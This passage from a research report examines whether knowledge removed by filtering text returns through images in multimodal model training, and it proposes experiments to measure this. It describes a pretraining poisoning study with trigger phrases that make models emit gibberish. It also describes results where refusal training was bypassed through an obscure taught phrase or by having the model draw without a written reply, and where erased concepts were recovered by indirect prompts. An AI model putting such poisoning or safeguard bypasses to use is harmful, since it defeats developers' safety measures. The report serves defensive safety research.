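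Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closer to realistic conditions in *Hubble*. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted particular texts between 1 and 256 times. The larger model memorised texts after fewer copies. Both memorised less when the same number of copies was spread through the larger training set, so a developer can dilute unwanted material by adding other data.

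How well a model seemed to remember also depended on the prompt. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model could fill in missing details almost perfectly if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. A novice's question about a technique is more like the prompt with only a name.

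This makes the arrangement of the hazardous items nearly as important as their number. If the 50 items in the sparse case each show something different, each fact appears only once per pass through the data, which would rarely be enough. The 50,000 items in the dense case could show 1,000 facts 50 times each, which is within the range where *Hubble* found substantial memorisation. The repeats might also be different photographs of the same thing instead of exact copies, which could help the model. In a separate run, Wei and colleagues inserted reworded versions of each biography. At high numbers of repetitions, the larger model answered better when given only a name if it had trained on reworded versions instead of identical copies.

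Timing also matters. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models gradually forget a fact between encounters, following a power law. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. It memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout training. Many open models learn to read images after most of their text training is over, so they see the images at the stage when they are most likely to retain them. Frequency and timing do not explain everything, however. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed a one-billion-parameter model through training, found that how often a fact appeared did not fully explain when the model learned or forgot it.

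### Why poisoning is an imperfect analogy

One well-known result seems to contradict the idea that dilution protects a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted malicious documents in the pretraining data of 72 models, which ranged from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

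A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for models of the same size also made no difference. The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest training set. That is more than a thousand times the estimate's sparse case but only a third of its dense case.

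If hazardous knowledge worked like this, a developer could not rely on the rest of the data to dilute the effect of a fixed number of hazardous pictures. But the 250 documents all taught one very simple association. A procedure consists of many different facts, and 250 pictures of it might show each fact only a few times. The attackers also used a trigger that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data counteracted the association. And the model didn't have to learn anything new about the world. It only had to learn when to produce random tokens, or German in a second version of the attack, which it already had to be able to do.

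The poisoned documents were also text, so the experiments did not test transfer from pictures. Even the simple behavior the poison taught faded when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, although slowly and at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Their results are still relevant because they show that a share of the training data far too small to notice in an audit can change what a model does, so a low *p* is not reassuring by itself when *N* is in the billions.

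### Unsafe pictures from safe training data

The estimate assumes a capability returns only through hazardous items that a filter missed. *No Safe Dose* raises the possibility that harmless items are enough to restore it. The researchers trained image generators with 1.2 billion weights on up to 8 million captioned images, varying only the number and share of images that the classifier LlavaGuard had labelled unsafe. They then had each model produce 10,000 images, nine tenths from prompts that asked for unsafe content.

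With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6 percent of the output was unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6 percent when 1.2 percent of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4 percent when 9.6 percent were. Ordinary prompts produced unsafe images only about 1 percent of the time, regardless of the training data.

Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed probably contributed to the result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The team retrained the model using only images that LlavaGuard and three other classifiers all rated safe, which removed nearly 15 percent of the supposedly clean set. The resulting model still produced unsafe images 13.6 percent of the time. In the original clean set, a majority of the other three classifiers had flagged only 1 percent of the images.

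The team's preferred explanation is that a generator that has learned what people, knives and red liquid look like from separate harmless pictures can combine them when prompted. Some of the knowledge also came from outside the image collection, through a ready-made text encoder (the component that turns a prompt into numbers) that had been trained separately. Replacing it with an encoder trained to avoid unsafe content lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

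The study also suggests that the proportion of unsafe images matters, not only their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe output in a set of 8 million and 26.2 percent in a set of 1 million. Dilution also reduced the effect in *Hubble*, but not in the poisoning experiments. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a general tendency to produce unsafe pictures differs from a response to one rare phrase.

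Composition seems much less likely to produce precise technical knowledge. A prompt for a violent picture supplies the combination for the model to draw, whereas someone who asks how to carry out a procedure needs the model to supply the combination that works. A procedure with ten steps and four plausible options for each would have about a million versions, and knowing what every option looks like would not identify the right one. Countless different images also count as unsafe, and a classifier can identify them from the image alone, while a wrong procedure can look exactly like a correct one.

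The differences between kinds of unsafe content support the same conclusion. Nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on the training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to them. The team suggests that a model needs examples to learn what something specific looks like, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends more on context. A laboratory technique that people recognise by its details seems to belong with nudity and sexual content, for which removing examples helped most.

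A capable model might still work out missing steps by reasoning from ordinary biology, as a trained scientist could. This would be a kind of composition, and more harmless data would make it easier. But the model could do it even if the developer had filtered the hazardous pictures as well as the text, so a better image filter would not prevent it. Such reasoning would raise *A*, the score with both filtered, as well as *B*, the score with only the text filtered.

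## Risks that do not depend on recalling visual knowledge in words

The estimates so far include *t*, the fraction of visually learned facts that a model can put into words, because they concern text answers from memory. A user can avoid relying on the model to recall visual knowledge in words by showing it a picture and asking about it, or by asking it to draw one. With the made-up values used at the start, the model can state only 2.5 percent of the removed facts in text answers, but it has learned 25 percent of them and might be able to use them in other ways.

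### Asking about a picture

A text filter limits what a model knows, but has much less effect on what it can do with material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's biology collection. They wanted questions that experts could answer unaided, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the filtered model saw only the question ("closed-book"), it scored close to chance. When it also saw the abstract ("open-book"), it scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

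O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book version to a web search that always returns the right passage. They suggest the filtered model still did slightly worse because the best answers draw on memory as well as the prompt. Adding Circuit Breaking stopped the filtered model from using the abstracts. But every defence failed when they fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then gave them the open-book test.

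These models could not take images as input, and the answers were written in the abstracts, whereas pictures seldom contain explicit answers. How far the result extends to pictures depends on what they show. If the picture is a photograph of a printed page, the model only has to read the text. If it shows an ordinary problem, such as mould in a dish, the model needs some skill in reading images and some everyday biology, both of which it can learn from data that no hazard filter would remove. The model needs the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out only when the question is about how a hazardous procedure should look, and unfiltered pictures might have supplied that knowledge.

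Filtering hazardous pictures would remove this stored knowledge but not the general skill. If a test's questions included pictures, the general skill would raise both *A*, the score with text and pictures filtered, and *B*, the score with only text filtered. The difference between the two scores would reflect what the model had learned from the hazardous pictures.

Some evidence suggests that models can use such knowledge better when given a picture. Wen and colleagues' photograph-trained models named everyone from new photographs, but only about two thirds of people from descriptions. However, every training photograph came with the person's name as the answer. A model trained on unlabelled film of a technique might learn what the technique usually looks like without learning what it is for or which variations ruin it. If training counts only errors in text, the model might not even learn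 what the technique looks like.

For a novice seeking technical help, a model that comments on their photographs is probably the most useful alternative to a text answer from memory. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has a search tool can use it without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for photographs, because a novice may not see what went wrong in a photograph of their own failed experiment, and no web page discusses that photograph. A model that comments on it gives some of the help a supervisor would.

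But most of that help would come from the general skill, so it would be available even if the developer had filtered out every hazardous picture. Text-only models do well on virology troubleshooting questions, which suggests that users can often get similar help by describing the problem. The extra risk from hazardous pictures in the training data is therefore much smaller than the total risk from letting users upload photographs.

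### Asking for a picture

The refusal experiment by Aerni and colleagues shows that a model can draw something its developer wants it to refuse. The experiment used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for such content. After text-only refusal training, Janus-Pro refused 89 percent of requests for these pictures that used the ordinary word, but only 24 percent of those that used an obscure phrase the team had taught it.

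The phrase "secondary balance units" is very rare online. The refusal training had covered deliberate misspellings of the ordinary word, but not this phrase. Refusal rates varied a lot among the three training runs, but the rare phrase consistently led to fewer refusals. The models never refused to draw safe objects such as a bench.

The team also made the models skip the written reply and start drawing immediately. The models could still draw feet, because the refusal training had changed when they refused to draw without reducing their ability to do it.

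The experiment did not test a pretraining filter. If a filter deletes a picture along with its caption, the model can't learn from that picture, so the comparison applies only to pictures that get past the filter. Text-only models can also refuse a request in familiar words and accept it in unfamiliar ones, so the gap between 89 and 24 percent may be partly due to wording as well as to the separation between text and images.

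Image generators show a similar weakness when developers try to erase a concept by its name. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a method that stopped a generator from drawing horses when the prompt named them, but not when it named only things that usually appear with horses. Across five concepts, a more thorough method cut the success rate of such indirect prompts to 3.5 percent, but it badly damaged related concepts, leaving them with a score of only 18.0. Another method preserved them much better, with a score of 85.1, but indirect prompts still recovered the erased concept 24.5 percent of the time. Thoroughly erasing a laboratory technique might likewise worsen a model's drawings of ordinary laboratory work.

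An attacker would not know which prompt to use, whereas Aerni and colleagues had chosen the rare expression themselves. If a hazardous diagram got past the filter under a dull title, the model has linked it to that title, and someone looking for the technique would not know to prompt with it. Indirect prompts might produce a similar image, but the user could not tell whether it was a faithful copy or a plausible picture of an ordinary laboratory.

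Even an accurate picture is of limited use as an instruction. It can show the parts of an apparatus and how they fit together, but usually not the quantities, the timing or the reasons for each step. ChatGPT-5 drew film posters accurately, but those are among the most widely copied images on the web. A model would probably reproduce a rare diagram less well, and its mistakes would look as convincing as the parts it got right. A generated drawing would therefore mainly help someone who already understood the procedure, and would help most with the layout of equipment. A model that generates video could in principle also show movement and the order of steps, but the study tested only still images.

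### Removing knowledge through text alone

A developer who suspects that hazardous pictures got into the training data might try, after pretraining, to remove what the model learned from them. Text is the easiest material to collect for this, so it matters whether removal through text also affects knowledge that came from pictures.

Wen and colleagues tested this on their 100 invented people, using one model that had learned the names from photographs and another that had learned them from written descriptions. A common unlearning method, which trains a model away from the correct answers, damaged the models too much. The team instead continued training with a wrong name for each person and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell. They ran four experiments, training each model once with photographs and once with descriptions.

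When Wen and colleagues made a model unlearn the names using the same kind of data it had learned them from, accuracy fell by similar proportions on photographs and descriptions. Much of the knowledge survived when they used the other kind. If a model had learned from photographs, training it on descriptions with wrong names mainly reduced its accuracy on descriptions, and it could still name most of the people it had known from photographs. If it had learned from descriptions, training it on photographs with wrong names reduced its accuracy notably less on descriptions than on photographs. They plot these drops without giving percentages.

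The experiment with a photograph-trained model and written descriptions comes closest to the developer's situation, but it may make removal look too easy because the model had learned the names in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. The same unlearning procedure removed the fine-tuned knowledge much faster.

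Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on real knowledge in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*. They chose 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise both by name and by picture. They tried to remove facts about these subjects using either text alone or the same text with a picture in place of the name. The table gives results for the strongest of their four methods on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

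| Material used for removal | Accuracy when the question names the subject (%) | Accuracy when the question shows the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text alone | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text with pictures | 62.9 | 45.2 |

Removing knowledge using text alone cut accuracy by 41 percent of its original value on questions with names, but by only 14 percent on questions with pictures. In one example, a model said it did not know Taylor Swift's birthplace when the question named her, but gave the town when the question showed her photograph. Removal using pictures carried over better to the other type of question, cutting accuracy by 45 percent on questions with pictures and 26 percent on questions with names. This asymmetry appeared with all four methods and in a model four times as large.

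However, a birthplace is a written fact, and the model uses the photograph only to identify the person. A model pretrained on filtered text would not have learned the fact, so it could not give it in response to any photograph. In this respect, the result by Liu and colleagues favors filtering over unlearning. Knowledge that came from the pictures themselves could still survive a text filter, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

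Other unlearning methods also break one connection and leave the rest. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026) found that some methods for removing copyrighted characters and logos worked well on text questions but much less well on questions with pictures. According to the paper, these methods probably cut the associations between words but left the visual concept in place.

Chew and colleagues found the opposite pattern with RMU, a method introduced with WMDP to remove hazardous knowledge. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions with pictures from 88.8 to 2.5 percent, while accuracy on the text versions fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent. Random guessing would score well above 2.5 percent, so RMU probably disrupted the model's answers to the picture questions. Another method lowered accuracy on both versions, to 13.9 percent with pictures and 31.1 percent in text,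 but it also lowered accuracy on picture questions about subjects the model was supposed to retain, from 86.7 to 56.7 percent.

Text-only training has worked much better at stopping harmful answers. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used only text to train the language part of several models to refuse instead of giving harmful responses. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of harmful answers fell from 75.7 to 7.5 percent on one set of prompts combining pictures and text, and from 37.5 to 1.8 percent on another. The team attributes this to the models turning every input into a form that the language part processes, so that changing this part protects against harmful prompts in both pictures and text. Including pictures in the training brought no benefit and took up to six times as much computing.

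Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the test on three models that connect pictures to text in different ways. After text-only training, fewer than 0.5 percent of responses to harmful picture prompts were harmful. Training with pictures carried over less well to text, where 13.9, 9.7 and 2.8 percent of responses remained harmful. But a more varied set of pictures recovered up to 58 to 69 percent of the behaviour that text-only training had seemed to suppress.

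The picture prompts in that study were images of written requests, so the models could respond to the same words they had learned to refuse. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured harmful responses, not the loss of particular facts. A refusal can block an answer whether the question arrives as text or as an image, but a model may have separate ways of recalling a fact from a name and from a photograph. Text-only training can therefore help prevent harmful written answers to questions that include pictures without erasing what the model learned from pictures.

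The gap in removal adds to the risk by leaving a model able to recognise or draw something that its developer believes has been removed. The gap does not by itself give anyone technical instructions, and a user would still need a suitable picture or prompt to make use of what the model retains.

### Why modal aphasia supports both positions

The modal aphasia that Aerni and colleagues describe makes it harder for a model to turn visual knowledge into text answers, but also harder for text-based safeguards to reach that knowledge. It can also mislead a developer who tests only in text, because a filtered model might score at chance on WMDP-Bio and still recognise or draw things the filter was supposed to keep out.

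For technical instructions, the protection from filtering text probably outweighs the exposure from leaving images unfiltered. In writing, a model can give quantities, order and reasons, and can answer follow-up questions, while a drawing from memory usually gives much less. With nudity, however, the picture itself is the harm, so a model's inability to describe it doesn't prevent that harm.

Training models to link pictures with words lets them state more of what they have seen, but it might also make removal through text more effective. Balaji and colleagues improved the transfer of removal directly by concentrating the training on the parts of the model that most affected transfer, which cut the remaining harmful text responses in LLaVA from 13.9 to 1.4 percent. Nobody has tested whether such methods would remove facts a model learned only from pictures. Filtering the pictures before training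 avoids that uncertainty because it does not depend on how well the model connects them with words.

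## Experiments that would decide the question

The most direct test would be to train four models from scratch, differing only in whether the developer filtered the text, the visual data, both or neither. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of December 2026. The design is this report's own proposal, and it extends O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered models to visual data.

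| | Visual data filtered | Visual data unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| **Text filtered** | *A* | *B* |
| **Text unfiltered** | *D* | *C* |

Each letter is a model's accuracy on the filtered subject. The recovery fraction, as before, is

*R* = (*B* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*).

If *A* is 27 percent, *B* 30 percent and *C* 50 percent, *R* is 3/23, or 13 percent. The formula doesn't use *D*, but *C* − *D* shows how much the pictures add when a model has also been trained on the text. If *B* − *A* is large and *C* − *D* is close to zero, the pictures substitute for the missing text.

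### Setting up the four models

Medicine is a reasonable proxy domain here too, because a team could reuse the tests from Rathi and Radford, and there are plenty of medical photographs, scans and films. Medicine is probably much better illustrated than weapons-relevant science, so low recovery of the filtered medical knowledge would be reassuring, but high recovery might overstate the risk.

The text filter should check all the text it could access in practice, including captions, transcripts and legible writing in pictures. When it rejects a caption, it should also remove the picture. The visual filter then removes the medical pictures that remain. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) gives a precedent for filtering both text and images. To keep certain objects out of a model's training data, the researchers deleted every image-text pair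 whose text named one of the objects or whose image probably contained one. The image check was meant to catch errors such as a zebra captioned as a giraffe. Together, the checks removed at most 9 percent of the data.

The same paper illustrates why the models need to be trained from scratch. The researchers removed zebras from LLaVA's image training data, but its language model could still answer questions about zebras, presumably because its earlier text training had covered them.

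All four models should be trained on the same number of words and pictures, so the developer has to replace whatever the filters remove. The replacements should resemble the originals. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that training on real photographs alongside text made a model slightly worse at predicting text than a text-only model, while plain coloured backgrounds made it better. If the developer replaced surgical films with simple drawings, *A* might rise for reasons unrelated to medicine.

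The concept-removal experiment in that study is also the closest published design. Its models correspond roughly to *A*, *B* and *C* and used equal amounts of data and computing. But the researchers tested the models on questions about pictures and on image generation instead of text-only recall, and they trained each model only once.

Nobody has gone further, probably because the experiments would take so much computing time. Each full training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Training four models three times each at that size would take nearly 190,000 GPU-hours, not counting the extra time needed to train on images.

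### Why a small recovery is hard to detect

O'Brien and colleagues sorted WMDP-Bio into 868 questions that are hard to guess and 405 that are easy, which confirms the total of 1,273.

When a model answers *n* independent questions with accuracy *p*, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That comes to 1.24 percentage points for the model at 27 percent and 1.28 for the model at 30 percent. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

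√(1.24² + 1.28²) ≈ 1.8 points.

The 3-point gap is therefore only 1.7 standard errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for *R* runs from about zero to 27 percent, so the result would be consistent with both sides of the argument. If the true gap were 3 points, an experiment of this size would have only about a 40 percent chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

More questions would help, but slowly, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Detecting a 3-point gap 80 percent of the time would take about 3,550 questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation.

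A paired analysis would need fewer questions. Two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 1.8 to about 1.3 points, and 1,800 questions would be enough. The correlation could well be lower here, because two filtered models scoring near 25 percent get many of their correct answers by luck. Miller also suggests scoring the probability a model assigns to the right answer, instead of one sampled answer, which removes the randomness of sampling.

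These figures treat the questions as independent, but some questions probably test overlapping facts from the same scientific paper. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Nobody outside the team that built WMDP-Bio can make this correction properly, because the team has not said which paper each question came from.

The real models would also be harder to compare than the worked example suggests. The next table shows how two models from O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered one and the most strictly filtered one, scored on three versions of WMDP-Bio. The last two columns give the smallest recovery fraction that a comparison on each version could detect 80 percent of the time.

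| Version | Questions | Unfiltered (%) | Filtered (%) | Gap (points) | Detectable *R*, unpaired (%) | Detectable *R*, paired, correlation 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 12.9 | 42 | 30 |
| Hard to guess | 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 8.5 | 75 | 53 |
| Each answer scored separately | 1,076 | 36.3 | 24.4 | 11.9 | 44 | 31 |

A recovery of 13 percent would be undetectable on all three. A stronger unfiltered model may be the most effective remedy, because *R* is the effect divided by the gap, and a stronger model would widen the gap. Doubling the gap narrows the uncertainty in *R* about as much as quadrupling the number of questions.

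Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data score differently if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. *20/20 Vision Language Models* reports a standard deviation between runs of 2.47 points per capability for models trained on an ordinary data mixture, and 0.82 points for models trained on a carefully curated one. At 2.47 points, two single runs would typically differ by about 3.5 points even if the pictures had no effect, which is more than the gap in the example. Reducing this source of error to 1 point would take about 12 runs of each model, or two if the standard deviation were 0.82 points. Both standard deviations come from tests with pictures, so a pilot study would have to measure the variation on medical or biology questions.

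### Cheaper tests

Four smaller experiments could each examine part of the path. All are proposals made here, but they borrow from published work.

| Test | Link of the path | Nearest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Add vision training to released filtered models | Learning and transfer together | O'Brien and colleagues' models, so far text-only |
| Plant invented visual-only facts in known amounts | Learning and transfer, as the amount varies | Li and colleagues, with about 25 pictures per fact |
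| Count relevant material in a visual collection | Survival | Audits for nudity, violence and similar harms |
| Trace correct answers back to training items | Transfer, and whether the answer came from a picture at all | Influence estimates for text models |

**Vision training for the Deep Ignorance models.** O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, so the expensive half of the four-model design already exists. A team could train a copy of each model on each of two image sets, one with the relevant biology and one without, and score the four resulting models. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a vision-trained version.

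*Multimodal View Training* (Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to do it. The researchers attached ready-made image and audio encoders to text-only language models through small connecting networks, which they trained to reproduce written sentences from speech and from images of the printed words. They then trained the language models on text, images and audio, discarded the encoders and tested the models in text. The images contained only printed words, so the experiment is evidence that the method works, but not that purely visual content transfers to text.

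An experiment that adds vision late in training may underestimate transfer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that models given pictures late relied on what they had already learned from text and adjusted their visual components less. A null result would therefore apply best to models that add vision late, as many open models do, and less well to models trained on pictures from the start. The models in this experiment can also process only 2,048 tokens at once. Eight pictures at 256 tokens each, a common figure, would fill that space, so the experiment could not test long films.

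**A dose-response curve.** A team could also use invented facts like those of Li and colleagues to measure how many pictures a model needs to learn a fact. In one pretraining run, the team could plant 200 invented facts at each of five doses (1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 different pictures per fact), or about 68,000 pictures in all. Planting another 1,000 facts as sentences at the same doses would show how many pictures teach a fact as well as one sentence does. That ratio is the second least certain part of the estimate *E*, after the frequency of hazardous pictures.

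Learning is also much easier to detect with invented facts than with WMDP-Bio. If each answer is an arbitrary three-digit number, guessing scores almost nothing, so ten correct answers out of 200 would be clear evidence of learning. On a four-option test, the same 5 percent would be hard to distinguish from lucky guesses.

Raising the share of unsafe images in a fixed amount of training also raises how often the model sees them. To separate the two effects, *No Safe Dose* trained one model for twice as long at the same share, 0.6 percent. Its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, and the team concluded that the share mattered more than total exposure. This may not hold for recall of particular facts, so an experiment with planted facts should also vary the amount of other data and the length of training separately.

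**A census** could measure how common hazardous pictures are in the training data. By the estimate *E*, the smallest published dose corresponds to about one hazardous picture in 250,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, inspectors would have to look at about 750,000 random pictures and find none. At ten seconds each, that would take inspectors who know the subject about 2,100 hours. A targeted search with a classifier would be faster. Researchers could start by counting the medical pictures that a text filter misses, and publish their methods in full.

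**Tracing answers.** Some methods estimate how much each training item contributed to a given output. Rathi and Radford cite work by Grosse and colleagues that did this for individual tokens of text. If researchers applied such a method to a model trained on filtered text and unfiltered pictures, it might show whether a correct answer came from a picture, a caption or a sentence that the filter missed. They would need to confirm the estimate by removing the suspected items and retraining a small model.

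Luck is a serious problem for this test. In the worked example, if the two models' answers were independent, the model with unfiltered pictures would get about 279 questions right that the fully filtered model got wrong, and the reverse would happen on 241. Only the difference of 38 reflects recovered knowledge, and researchers couldn't tell which 38 questions those were. They would have to trace answers that appear in several training runs, or use planted facts that a model can't guess.

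### Controls

A caption can reveal information that the model was supposed to learn from the picture. Li and colleagues checked for such leaks, and also balanced the answers so that no value was much more common than others. With real pictures, a stronger check is to train an extra model on the captions alone, as plain text. If its score rises as much as *B*'s does, the improvement came from the captions.

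Some WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the options, and all three picked the right answer on 405 questions. Excluding those questions would measure knowledge more cleanly, but it would also shrink the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because the filter made its largest difference on them, lowering accuracy from 73 to 49 percent. Open questions that the model answers in its own words would avoid this tradeoff but would be harder to grade.

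Scores can also rise without the model gaining relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make them more ignorant, but the models' scores often went up. The team suspects that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. Pictures of ordinary laboratories might raise scores in the same way. Practice with multiple-choice questions alone raised the scores of both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points on the harder subset, two thirds of the gap in the worked example.

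Kulshreshtha and colleagues raised recall on reworded questions from 42.3 to as much as 57.5 percent by presenting the same questions as text, speech and printed images, without giving the models any new facts. Pictures might likewise strengthen the little medical knowledge that the text filter missed, without adding any of their own. An extra run with the same medical pictures attached to the wrong names could separate this effect from learning new facts from the pictures, because it would keep the general look of the subject but destroy the particular facts.

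Ready-made image encoders have usually been trained on huge collections of captioned web images that no one filtered for the experiment. Using the same encoder in all four models makes the comparison fair, but the encoder may help them learn from medical pictures more easily than a fully filtered system could. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also trained models on raw pixels without an encoder and found the same broad trends, so a team could leave the encoder out.

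*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes useful checks on the measurement, including a comparison where the true difference is known to be zero and one where it is known to be real. In the four-model test, the first would compare two runs on identical data. The second would compare a filtered model with one trained on the same data plus a known amount of the removed medical text. If the test can't detect the restored text, its failure to detect an effect of pictures would be very weak evidence that they have none.

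Finally, each model should take three separate sets of tests:

- **Text alone**, which gives the recovery fraction for written answers from memory.
- **Questions with pictures**, which could reveal knowledge that the model can't put into words. These should exclude questions that a model can answer without looking, as the tests in *20/20 Vision Language Models* do.
- **Text after fine-tuning**, with accuracy measured at regular intervals while *A* and *B* train on the same medical text. If *B* catches up with the unfiltered model much sooner, the pictures have weakened the filter even if both models started at chance.

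For a unified model, the text test should also let the model draw before it answers, since drawing first greatly improved recall for one of Li and colleagues' models.

### Results that would favour each position

The strongest evidence that visual data matters would be a recovery fraction clearly above zero on text-only questions, in several training runs, with no similar rise in the captions-only and wrong-name models. The case would be stronger if the fraction rose with the number of relevant pictures, or if there were a large reduction in the fine-tuning needed, which would matter particularly for open-weight models. If *B* beat *A* only on questions with pictures, the concern would still be real, but it would apply only to people who have a suitable photograph to show the model.

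Supporters of the opposing view would have to name in advance the largest recovery they consider negligible, then show that the true value is smaller. A statistically nonsignificant difference would not be enough, since a small experiment will usually produce one whatever the truth. Suppose they chose a limit of 10 percent, which is 2.3 points in the worked example. If the pictures had no effect, showing that the recovery is below this limit with 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of success would take about 4,600 questions, or 2,300 with a paired analysis and a correlation of 0.5. A limit of 5 percent would require four times as many questions in either case.

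A less expensive test would be for specialists to count the relevant content that appears only in visual form in several large collections. If they found almost none, transfer would hardly matter for those collections, however good models became at it. Finding a lot would not be enough to settle the question, because models might not learn from it.

The 10 percent limit is arbitrary, and test accuracy can't justify it. Studies that measure how well novices perform a harmless laboratory task with and without each model's help would give a better basis for a limit. But they would be slow and expensive, and they would need models good enough to be worth consulting.

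### What would remain unknown for larger models

An affordable version of the four-model test would probably use models of a few billion weights at most, far smaller than the leading systems. Running it at several sizes would show a trend, but the existing evidence conflicts on which direction to expect. Wen and colleagues found that the transfer rate between pictures and text hardly changed with model size, while Rathi and Radford found that text filtering became more effective as models grew. Larger models also learn rarer facts, so they might learn something from pictures that don't affect a small model.

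For this reason, a positive result in small models would be easier to extend to large ones than a null result. A team could add the same planted facts to the training data of models of different sizes and see whether the number of pictures needed per fact falls as the models get larger. A steady fall would allow a cautious forecast for larger models, but it would not rule out an abrupt change at an untested size or a change caused by a new training method.

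Developers of the largest models could run the planted-facts test themselves by adding the pictures before training starts and asking the questions afterwards. The extra cost would be small, since 68,000 harmless pictures would be a tiny addition to a pretraining set of billions. Aerni and colleagues had to use film posters to test ChatGPT-5 because outsiders cannot control what such a model is trained on. Planted facts would give the developer a much cleaner measurement on the actual system, though the test would still cover arbitrary facts rather than working procedures.
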